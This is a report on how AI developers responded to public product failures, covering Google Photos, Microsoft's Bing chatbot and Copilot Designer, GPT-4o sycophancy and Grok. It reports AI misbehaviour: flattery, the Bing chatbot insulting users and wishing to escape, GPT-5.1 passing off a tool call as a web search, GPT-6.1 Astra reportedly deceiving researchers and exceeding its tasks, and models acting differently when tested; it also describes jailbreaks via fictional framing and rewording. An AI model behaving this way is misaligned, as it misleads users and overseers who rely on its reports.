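# How AI developers changed their launch processes after public chatbot failures

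## How a chatbot is released and how the public finds its faults

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that is trained to predict text using an enormous amount of it, then trained further in how to answer. Developers such as Microsoft, Google, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and xAI (the maker of Grok) test their products before release, but the tests miss some faults. Several times since 2015, users or reporters have found a serious fault in a new product, the evidence has spread on social media and in the press, and the developer has had to act in a hurry. In this report, "public exposure" means the discovery and spread, by users or reporters, of a fault in a released product.

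A developer can usually stop the embarrassing output within days. It is harder for outsiders to see whether the developer checks its next product better, which matters more because that product will have its own faults.

### The stages of a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how a chatbot reaches its users. The company published it on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI was describing its own embarrassing failure, but the account is fairly frank. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title, likened it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

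OpenAI starts an update with a model that has already learned to predict text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people, in two parts. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals strongly affects how the finished chatbot behaves. OpenAI often tries out many small changes to this training separately and then merges them into one candidate, so the combination is new when the evaluations begin.

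The candidate then goes through launch review, the checks and approvals a model must pass before release. OpenAI lists offline evaluations first. These test the model on fixed sets of prompts before users see it, and they cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, looking for anything that feels wrong and that a scored test might miss. OpenAI informally calls these spot checks "vibe checks".

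Safety evaluations are a separate group of tests. In May 2025, OpenAI's focused mostly on harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, but the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. If a model might be at the frontier of capability, staff checked whether it could contribute to severe harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Frontier models and risky new kinds of product also went through red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the system fail. A routine update to an existing chatbot did not necessarily go through the severe-harm checks or red teaming.

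The last step before release was an A/B test. A small share of users gets the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of use with those of other users.

Only some of OpenAI's pre-launch checks could stop a launch. The company described its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a failure could by itself halt the release. It also had evaluations for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used them more to track progress over time than to block releases. It had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. Managers considered spot checks and A/B tests in their final decision, but neither could block a launch on its own, and OpenAI still released an update that some testers thought slightly "off". Outsiders can easily overlook the difference between tests that block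 a launch and tests that only track a fault, but it means a company can know about a fault, measure it, and still release the product.

After approving an update, the developer rolls it out and monitors it. The April 2025 update reached everyone over a Thursday and Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. On Monday they began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

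### Why users find what testers miss

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day. If query number *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* queries is

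1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a fault turns up in one answer in 100,000, whatever the query. A test with 1,000 prompts then has about a 1% chance of showing it, while a million answers to real users will contain about ten examples. The 1% figure overstates the testers' chances, because it assumes that their prompts resemble what users type.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method needs a defined behaviour to look for, so it is of little help with a fault that nobody at the company has thought of.

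People also use chatbots in ways that testers don't. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group. A week later, the company reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* (2023) that conversations of 15 or more questions could draw the chatbot into a tone its designers had not intended. Some people had talked to it for two hours, and some were using the search tool for what Microsoft called "social entertainment", a purpose it "didn't fully envision". Six days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* (2023), Microsoft said that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions, and that it had opened the preview to find unusual uses. OpenAI similarly admitted in 2025 that people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

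Users' backgrounds also help them find faults. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases in which ordinary users found harmful behaviour that formal audits had missed. It cites a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Anyone who attends a mosque would notice that error at once, but a tester who doesn't may never think to check for it.

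Shen and colleagues also found that users test better together. In 2020 a Twitter user posted an image that the site had automatically cropped to show him and leave out his Black colleague. Others posted their own images, some confirming the pattern and some offering counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the cropping for bias beforehand. Screenshots make this kind of group testing possible because they are easy to make, other people can try to reproduce what they show, and the company sees them at the same moment as everyone else. When a programmer in Brooklyn posted a screenshot of Google's photo app in 2015, a senior Google engineer replied in about two hours, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

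OpenAI has since tried to bring some of this variety into its testing before release. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count known kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and a separate audit looks for unknown kinds. Models can often recognise conventional tests and may behave differently as a result, but replayed conversations are harder to tell from real use. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real traffic, compared with nearly 100% for some conventional test sets.

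Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation. But across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. OpenAI also says that the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the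 spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had sent one message in a week, a fault at that rate would have appeared 2,500 times that week.

Public exposure also misses some faults. The most frequent misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in this series of models was "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, in which the model used a browser tool to do arithmetic and presented the action as a web search. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. A screenshot of this behaviour would be unlikely to spread widely. Users are good at finding faults that are visible and offensive or funny, so a developer that fixes only what users expose will remove those faults but may miss others.

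### What a developer can do about an exposed fault

The possible responses run from shallow to deep:

1. Block the output. After the 2015 screenshot, Google removed the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" from its photo software, and NPR (2021) noted that the block was still there more than two years later.
2. Restrict use. Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* (2023) that it was limiting conversations to five turns, a turn being one user message together with the chatbot's reply, and each user to 50 turns a day.
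3. Withdraw the feature or the version. Google switched off images of people in its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and OpenAI rolled back its update in 2025.
4. Repair the cause, by changing the data, training or design that produced the fault. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, traced Google's trouble partly to tuning that made the software show a range of people even where the request clearly ruled that out. A repair would have to change that tuning.
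5. Change the process, meaning the tests, rules or decisions that come before future releases. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" after the Gemini failure, in a note that NPR (2024) reviewed.

A symptom patch is a change that stops the exposed output from appearing but leaves its cause in place. Blocking a word is the clearest example. A rollback is harder to classify, because the earlier version may not have the fault, but the training methods that produced the bad version remain in place for the next attempt. A symptom patch is reasonable when a chatbot is doing harm and a new training run would take too long, but it becomes a problem if the company doesn't go on to fix the cause.

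That can easily happen. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a gardening chatbot, and a user asks which leaves in the garden are good in a salad. The chatbot recommends foxglove, which is poisonous. A screenshot of the answer spreads, and by evening the company has installed a filter that replaces any answer containing the word "foxglove" with an apology. Reporters repeat the question, get the apology, and stop covering the story. The filter also blocks harmless answers, such as advice on when to plant foxgloves.

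The error came from an old web forum in the training data whose members mixed up edible and poisonous plants. The forum is still in the data, so the chatbot will keep recommending lily of the valley. Removing the forum would fix the cause, but the launch review would still contain no questions about whether plants are safe to eat. Next year's model, trained on newer data that includes a similar forum, would pass the review just as easily. To change the process, the company would add a few hundred such questions to the test set and adopt a rule that a bad score delays the release.

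### The main cases

The table lists the best-known cases and the developer's early response to each. Google Photos is a photo app, not a chatbot, but it is the earliest case and the clearest example of a blocked output. The account of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, comes from Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In *Grok's Meltdown*, Ticong (2025) reports that the episode lasted 16 hours.

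| Date | Product | What users or reporters exposed | Early response | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Google Photos | The app grouped photos of two Black people under "Gorillas" | Apology; labels removed | CBS News, NPR |
| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Long conversations drew strange and unintended replies | Cap on conversation length | Microsoft |
| February 2024 | Google's Gemini | Inaccurate and offensive images of people | Images of people switched off | Raghavan |
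| April 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o in ChatGPT | An update made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger | System prompt edited; rollback | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok | Antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler | Apology; xAI blamed "deprecated code" in an update | Engadget |

### What would count as an improvement

It is unclear whether public exposure reliably improves what developers do before release or only leads them to fix the fault that drew attention. A promise of better testing does not show improvement, and a year without public failures may be luck. A later launch in which the new process led the developer to catch a fault, or to delay or change the release, would settle the question. Such evidence is scarce, partly because companies seldom announce the faults they catch in private, so its absence is only weak evidence that their processes have not improved.

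OpenAI slowed the September 2026 release of its model GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing because the model's skill at cyberattacks might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI was already checking frontier models for cyber risk in May 2025, and it did not need a public embarrassment to start doing so.

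OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed a report that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had mostly just tracked deception until May 2025, when the sycophancy affair led it to promise to start treating deception as a reason to block a launch. The decision on Astra is consistent with that promise but does not show that the promise made the difference, since a company might well refuse to ship a model like that under any rules.

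## Blocking a word: Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google launched its Photos app in May 2015. The app recognised what was in users' pictures and sorted them under automatic labels. On the last Sunday of June, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer, posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "Gorillas". He added that only his photos with that friend set off the error.

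The engineer who replied, Yonatan Zunger, was Google's chief architect of social products. CBS News reported that he asked Alciné for permission to look at the data in his account and find out what had happened. Google's first fix did not work. The company then decided to stop giving any photo the "gorilla" tag, according to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015). Google adopted this block within days.

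A Google spokeswoman told the BBC that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (*Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*). Zunger promised "longer-term fixes" to both language and image recognition. The language work covered words that the software should treat carefully in photos of people, and the image recognition work included "better recognition of dark-skinned faces". Only the image recognition work would repair the cause, because a list of sensitive words is a subtler version of the block.

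Google's staff already knew that the software could mistake a person for an animal. Zunger said it used to tag people of all races as dogs "for similar reasons", International Business Times UK reported. About a month before Google's error, new tagging software at Flickr, a photo-sharing site, had identified a Black man and a white woman as apes. The 2015 error was an especially hurtful case of a known type of fault, and a tester could have thought to look for it.

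### Why the app made the mistake

Image-recognition software learns from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. If few of them show dark-skinned people, the software gets little practice at recognising them as people and may give too much weight to colour or lighting. Former Google employees told The New York Times in 2023 that the error occurred partly because the company had not put enough photos of Black people in the training data. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* attributes the same explanation to Google itself.

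The former employees' other explanation was that too few staff had tried the feature before release. The makeup of Google's workforce probably made this worse, since African Americans were 2% of its employees at the time, according to USA Today. If Google had picked 50 testers at random, there would have been about a 36% chance (0.98^50) that none was African American. Since the app made the error with only some of Alciné's photos, one or two Black testers could easily have missed it.

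The two explanations have different remedies, and blocking the label was neither of them. More varied training pictures would fix the cause of the error, while a larger and more varied group of testers would be a process change that is also useful for unrelated faults.

In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, writes that errors of this sort may also occur because the people who labelled the training pictures used racist tropes, or because the engineers didn't design the model with fairness in mind. He argues that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. In 2015, Alciné told the BBC that he wanted to know what kind of images and people Google had used to train the software.

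### How a label block works

An image classifier of the usual kind gives each picture a score for every label it knows, say from 0 to 1. The app shows a label only if its score is high enough. In symbols, picture *x* gets label *k* when

sₖ(x) ≥ tₖ,

where sₖ(x) is the score and tₖ is the threshold for that label. Blocking "gorilla" amounts to setting its threshold above 1, so that no picture can reach it. The classifier may still compute the same score as before, and may still be right about the animal, but the app withholds the result. A developer could also remove the label from the classifier altogether, and users would see no difference.

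A milder option than blocking a label is to require the software to be more certain before showing it. Google did this with the label "gun" after AlgorithmWatch found in 2020 that its image-labelling service applied it to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. When the testers put a light overlay on the same hand, the label became "tool". Google apologised, and Kayser-Bril reports that the service now shows "gun" only when the software is highly certain.

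Suppose a photo of a real gorilla scores 0.98 for "gorilla" and a photo of a person wrongly scores 0.70. A threshold of 0.90 keeps the first label and removes the second. But classifiers can also give wrong labels high scores. If the photo of the person scores 0.95, a threshold of 0.90 keeps the wrong label, and raising it to 0.99 removes both. Only blocking the label entirely guarantees that the app will never again show it on a photo of a person.

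Tests by two publications suggest that Google's software could still recognise animals it did not name. In a 2018 test by the magazine Wired, the app correctly found capuchin and colobus monkeys as long as the search left out the word "monkey". The New York Times found something similar in 2023 with Google Lens, a tool that searches the web using a picture. When its reporters gave Lens a photo of a gorilla, it returned pictures of other gorillas but no name.

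The Lens result is evidence that Google's software can recognise a gorilla, but not that it will never mistake a person for one, which was the error in 2015. Because Google Photos blocks the label, nobody outside Google can test for that error in the app.

### The tests of 2018 and 2023

Wired ran 40,000 images containing animals through Google Photos, according to New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018). The app was good at finding many animals, including pandas and poodles. It returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", but it found baboons, gibbons and marmosets. Dunja Đuđić Kalinin's account of the same test, *There, I fixed it*, also lists orangutans among the animals the app found.

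Google confirmed that the four searches failed because it was blocking the words. Đuđić Kalinin reports that the block on "gorilla" dated from 2015 and that Google had added the other three more recently. If so, the company had extended the patch while it was supposed to be working on a better fix. A Google spokesperson told Wired that image labelling was "still early" and "nowhere near perfect".

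Wired also searched for racial terms. "African American" returned only a photo of a grazing antelope. "Black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people of the right gender but of any race. Đuđić Kalinin takes this to mean that Google had restricted racial categories as well. Google may have done so, or the software may have learned "black" as a style of photograph and never learned race as a category.

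The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with a much smaller set of 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel reports that Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman confirmed that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Without that confirmation, a failed search among so few pictures could have been an ordinary miss. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in 2018, so the block had widened again.

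The newspaper also tried three other companies' photo services. The results for Amazon and Microsoft come from prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can't Find Monkeys*, a translated retelling of the newspaper's report.

| Service | Other animals, such as cats | Gorillas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Photos | Found | No results |
| Apple Photos | Found | No results, except where the word appeared in the picture |
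| Amazon Photos | Results for every search | Results, but mixed with almost all other primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | No results for any animal tried | No results |

OneDrive's search could not find any animal, so its failure to find gorillas does not suggest a block. Apple's failure is more suspicious because its app found particular animals accurately but missed most primates. Its only match for "gorilla" was a picture of a roll of Gorilla Tape, which has the word on its packaging. Apple declined to comment, so an intentional block is unconfirmed, but it is a fairly safe inference. Amazon's results mixed up some species, but they show that a large company could leave the label on and accept such errors.

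Google's 2015 scandal may have changed practice at Apple, whose product had the same gap eight years later. If Apple made the gap on purpose, it probably learned from Google's embarrassment and acted before it had a scandal of its own. But it would have copied a workaround that hid the misclassification without fixing its cause.

A search for published re-tests from 2024 to 2026 found none. The 2023 results may no longer hold, because Google has since combined the app's older search with Ask Photos, which uses Gemini models to answer more complex requests. A Gemini model might describe a gorilla without using the old labels, or Google might have kept the block.

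### Is the block a reasonable answer?

Google said in 2023 that it was keeping the block because the benefit of these labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, also defended the decision, telling The New York Times that the company had to weigh how often anyone needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist stereotype.

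Even a company that had done everything right might reasonably leave the gorilla label off. Suppose Google had improved the software until it labelled only one in ten million photos of people as gorillas. A service that processed a billion such photos would still make the mistake about 100 times, and any of the affected users could post a screenshot. Leaving the label off is only a minor inconvenience, because someone who wants their pictures of the zoo's gorillas can search by date or place.

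Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, objected that such problems need fixing because people must be able to trust the software in other situations. The block only stops one app from showing users one word. If the underlying confusion remains, it can cause errors in other labels or products, perhaps including some where a mistake would cause more harm than offense.

Kayser-Bril found some evidence of this in 2021. A Berlin lawyer had told AlgorithmWatch that his iPhone put some pictures of Black people under "Animal". The group ran two versions of an image through Google Vision, Google's online image-labelling service, which applied the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker-skinned characters. In further tests with cartoon characters, a dark overlay on the skin usually changed the label from human to animal. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at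 Google, called the result "unacceptable" and said that several teams were investigating.

The test was small, and much of it used cartoons. Apple's labels were also erratic: a white member of AlgorithmWatch's staff said that her children had once come up as "Animal". Google Vision is a different product from Google Photos, so the test does not show that Photos would have made the same mistake, though blocking the label "gorilla" would not prevent the label "mammal". Still, when the testers changed only the skin colour, the label changed too, six years after Google had promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

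The same thing happened with another Google product. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the first Google result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site, and such sites soon disappeared from the results for that search. Eight years later reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tried the phrase in a Google tool that suggests search terms to advertisers. Most of the suggestions were pornographic, while "White girls" produced none. Google removed the terms and said it was looking into how to prevent a recurrence, according to The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020). The earlier change to the search results had not led Google to correct the advertising tool.

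An essay in Gizmodo Australia argues from cases like these that technology companies fix "the source of the outrage", for example by censoring Lens, but leave alone the secretive system that produced it. This seems mostly right for the gorilla label. Google responded quickly and kept the bad label from coming back, but it also added words to the list for years, and outsiders have seen little sign of the promised repair. Google may have repaired the recognition software and kept the block as a precaution, but the block prevents outsiders from telling whether it did. This also removes most of the public pressure to finish the repair.

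However, prog.world reports that internal testing at Google caught a similar error in the company's Nest home-security camera before customers had the product, which could be a sign of a process change. It is hard to know how much weight to give this single, secondhand account, and it does not establish that the 2015 scandal was the reason the testers looked. If Google's staff did learn to check for this error, they did so for the camera but apparently not for Google Vision. That would be expected if they relied on memory and habit rather than a test that every image product had to pass.

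### Blocking prompts in Microsoft's image generator

Google Photos takes its labels from a fixed list, so Google could find every troublesome word and remove it. Users of image generators can type anything, but in early 2024 Microsoft still tried blocking words in its image generator, Copilot Designer, which it had launched in March 2023 using OpenAI's technology.

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had spent months testing the product and warned the company in December 2023 that it could produce violent and sexual images. Some of the worst came from requests that did not ask for them. On 6 March 2024 he sent letters to American regulators and Microsoft's board, as O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*. He accused the company of refusing to take the tool down despite repeated warnings, according to International Business Times UK's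 *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*.

Within two days Microsoft was blocking prompts that contained "pro choice", "pro life" or "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder (2024). It also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said that it was "continuously monitoring" the product and adding controls. Jones had warned the company internally about three months earlier. Microsoft may have made other changes in the meantime, but it added these blocks only after he went public.

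The word blocks stopped harmless requests but still let through objectionable images. The tool refused to draw people on either side of the abortion debate, though such pictures need not be offensive, and displayed a notice that it sometimes blocks "even safe content". The television network CNBC could still produce bloody scenes of car accidents, and a request for a car accident also returned pictures of women in revealing clothes on top of wrecked cars, which CNBC had not asked for. The Decoder noted that the tool still drew copyrighted Disney characters.

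Rewording a request got past at least one of the blocks. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reports that Copilot refused a very short request for an accident scene, then accepted a slightly longer and more polite version. One successful attempt does not give a failure rate, and image tools can respond differently each time to the same request. But a list of blocked phrases probably would not do much better. There are too many ways to ask for the same picture, and the model itself associates some innocent requests with gruesome or sexual images, which a filter on the user's words cannot change.

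Blocking a word works if the developer can list every output it wants to prevent, and it does little harm to users if they seldom need those outputs. Both were true of the gorilla label in Google Photos. In Copilot Designer, the list could never be complete, and the blocked phrases had many harmless uses. Google later withdrew AI-written summaries from certain kinds of search, a similar restriction on a much larger scale. Blocking words would not have fixed Microsoft's Bing chatbot the year before, because the trouble came from the length of the conversation.

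## Limiting conversation length: Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Conversations had no length limit at first, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Within days, users were posting replies from the chatbot that insulted them or declared love for them.

The most famous exchange was with Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose and that he was "not happily married" (Mollman, 2023, *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*). When a reporter for Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot about its bad press, it replied that two people had "harmed" it and that it would like to sue several publications for libel.

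Microsoft said that the Bing chatbot's strange replies took a lot of prompting to produce and that most people would not run into them. It reported that 71% of testers gave the AI-written answers a thumbs up in the first week, so the average ratings alone would have suggested a successful product. The company traced the strange replies to conversations of 15 or more questions. It said that a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

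### Why a long conversation changes the replies

A language model of this kind does not retain earlier turns by itself, so each time the user sends a message, the software assembles one long text for the model to continue. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the product's safeguards, this text contains the system prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and the new message.

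The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows. If the system prompt has *m* words and each completed turn adds *t* words, then after *n* turns the system prompt makes up

m / (m + nt)

of the two together. With 500 words of instructions and 250 words per turn, its share falls from 67% after one turn to 29% after five and 12% after fifteen. These numbers are only an illustration, and models do not treat all words equally. When a model chooses its next word, it gives each earlier word a weight, and training can teach it to weight instructions heavily. But the weights must add up to one, so a longer conversation gives the instructions more competition.

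The conversation also contains the model's own replies. The model has learned from human writing, in which quarrels usually continue, so one hostile reply makes another more likely. An annoyed user who responds with hostility increases that likelihood further.

Bing's software also did not clearly mark which words came from the user and which from the chatbot, and this caused some of the worst problems, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). A model that confuses the two speakers might continue the user's insults as if they were its own.

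Clearing the conversation doesn't change the model, which starts again with only its instructions, the new message and any fresh search results. Suppose each reply has a 1% chance of starting a quarrel. Someone who sends 50 messages then has about a 40% chance of getting into at least one, whether in one conversation or spread over ten. But a quarrel in a five-turn conversation can lead to at most four more hostile replies, while one in a 50-turn conversation could lead to dozens. A cap on length therefore mainly prevents escalation. It patches a symptom, but it is better targeted than blocking a word because the length of the conversation is part of what causes the fault.

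### The cap and its cost to users

On 17 February, Fortune (2023) relayed a New York Times report that Microsoft was considering limits. The same day, Microsoft capped users at five turns per conversation and 50 turns per day. After the fifth turn, users had to click a broom icon and start again.

To justify the cap, Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Neither figure shows how many conversations reached ten turns, which the cap also cut short. Five turns was only a third of the length at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so the cap left a wide safety margin but inconvenienced users who needed longer conversations. Someone planning a holiday, for example, might have to re-enter the dates and budget at the sixth question.

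The cap drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft said that many users had asked for longer chats to search more effectively. It promised to stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total. It also added a counter below each reply because users found it hard to predict when they would have to start again.

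Microsoft introduced two other measures at about the same time. One let users choose the chatbot's tone. "Precise" gave short answers focused on search, "Creative" gave longer and chattier ones, and "Balanced" was in between. This responded to the problem of the model copying the user's tone by giving users some control over the style, but the model could presumably still copy an angry user's tone.

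Microsoft's other measure was to make the chatbot refuse to discuss certain subjects. Mollman reports that when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, the chatbot now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. This was much closer to Google's block on the word "gorilla". It kept users from seeing the most embarrassing replies, and also made it harder for reporters to check whether the underlying behaviour had changed.

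### How Microsoft relaxed the cap

Microsoft began to raise the limits within a week. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) lists most of the increases. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reports two intermediate increases missing from that list, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports the June increase.

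| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Huculak |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | Huculak |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | Huculak |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

Microsoft was also working on the cause during these months. In late February it introduced tags that marked for the model who had said what. According to gHacks, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said that Microsoft needed the tags before it could introduce a new version of the system prompt, and needed the new prompt before it could allow longer conversations. When Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns, his colleague Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress" by the engineers, according to Digital Trends (2023).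 The cap was therefore a stopgap that gave Microsoft time to fix the problem at least partly, and in this respect it worked better than the gorilla block.

It is harder to tell how fully Microsoft fixed the chatbot's behavior in long conversations. In September 2023 Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30", and that the limit now mostly served to slow down automated users and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quotes him explaining that Microsoft could detect a change of subject automatically, but that doing so would require an extra call to the model and slow the service down. If almost nobody reached 30 turns, the lack of complaints about long conversations was weak evidence that the model behaved well in them.

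The limits ended at different times for different customers. In January 2024, Microsoft lifted the daily limit for users of the free version, by then called Copilot (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*, 2024). In February, Microsoft (2024) still listed the cap on each conversation among its safeguards. On 2 April, it announced it was removing both limits for licensed business customers. The change seems to have reached them slowly, because in May a business user complained about the "incredibly annoying" message that a conversation had reached its limit (Zhamatix, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*, 2024).

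Microsoft does not seem to have announced when the cap ended for everyone else. In *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice*, it later advertised unlimited use of Copilot's voice feature and invited people to have "an extended conversation". Microsoft's description of the consumer product, dated 10 November 2026, lists no limit on turns among its safeguards (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot may instead remind people to take a break after a long continuous conversation.

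A cap on conversation length could not have dealt with faults that a single message can trigger. A year after the Bing episode, when Microsoft was investigating harmful replies from the chatbot, Fortune (2024) described how users get round safeguards. Hyrum Anderson, who has written a book about attacks on AI systems, told the magazine that a chatbot might refuse to give dangerous instructions but include them in a fictional scene if a user asked for one.

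### The complaint from India

Microsoft said in February 2023 that internal testing would not typically turn up such long sessions. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called "Sidney". According to Mollman, the chatbot became rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, "I am perfect and superior."

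Mollman notes that Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble what Roose and others saw three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to Semafor, another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied to the complaint by asking whether it was about Bing.

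Parakhin claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Gupta's behaviour fits Microsoft's diagnosis. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) points out that Gupta grew more aggressive as the conversation went on, swearing at the chatbot and threatening to expose it. A model that copies the user's tone would respond badly to this. But angry users are common, so a company that puts a chatbot in a search engine should expect some.

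Microsoft's statement about internal testing may be true in a narrow sense, since the Indian users were members of the public. But it makes the failure look like an unavoidable limit of testing, when the company's own test had already revealed the fault. Microsoft apparently lacked a reliable way to get complaints from its support forum to its engineers. Two complaints are easy to overlook, and they look much more important in hindsight than they would have in November 2022, but collecting such complaints is a large part of why companies test products on real users.

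Scott was probably wrong about the laboratory as well. A tester could have spent an hour arguing with the chatbot, or had a second language model do it. According to Tech Wire Asia's *ChatGPT*, Sarah Bird, one of Microsoft's leaders in responsible AI, said at the launch that the company had developed a new way to use generative tools to identify risks. Microsoft may therefore already have had most of the tools it needed, but not tried long, argumentative conversations.

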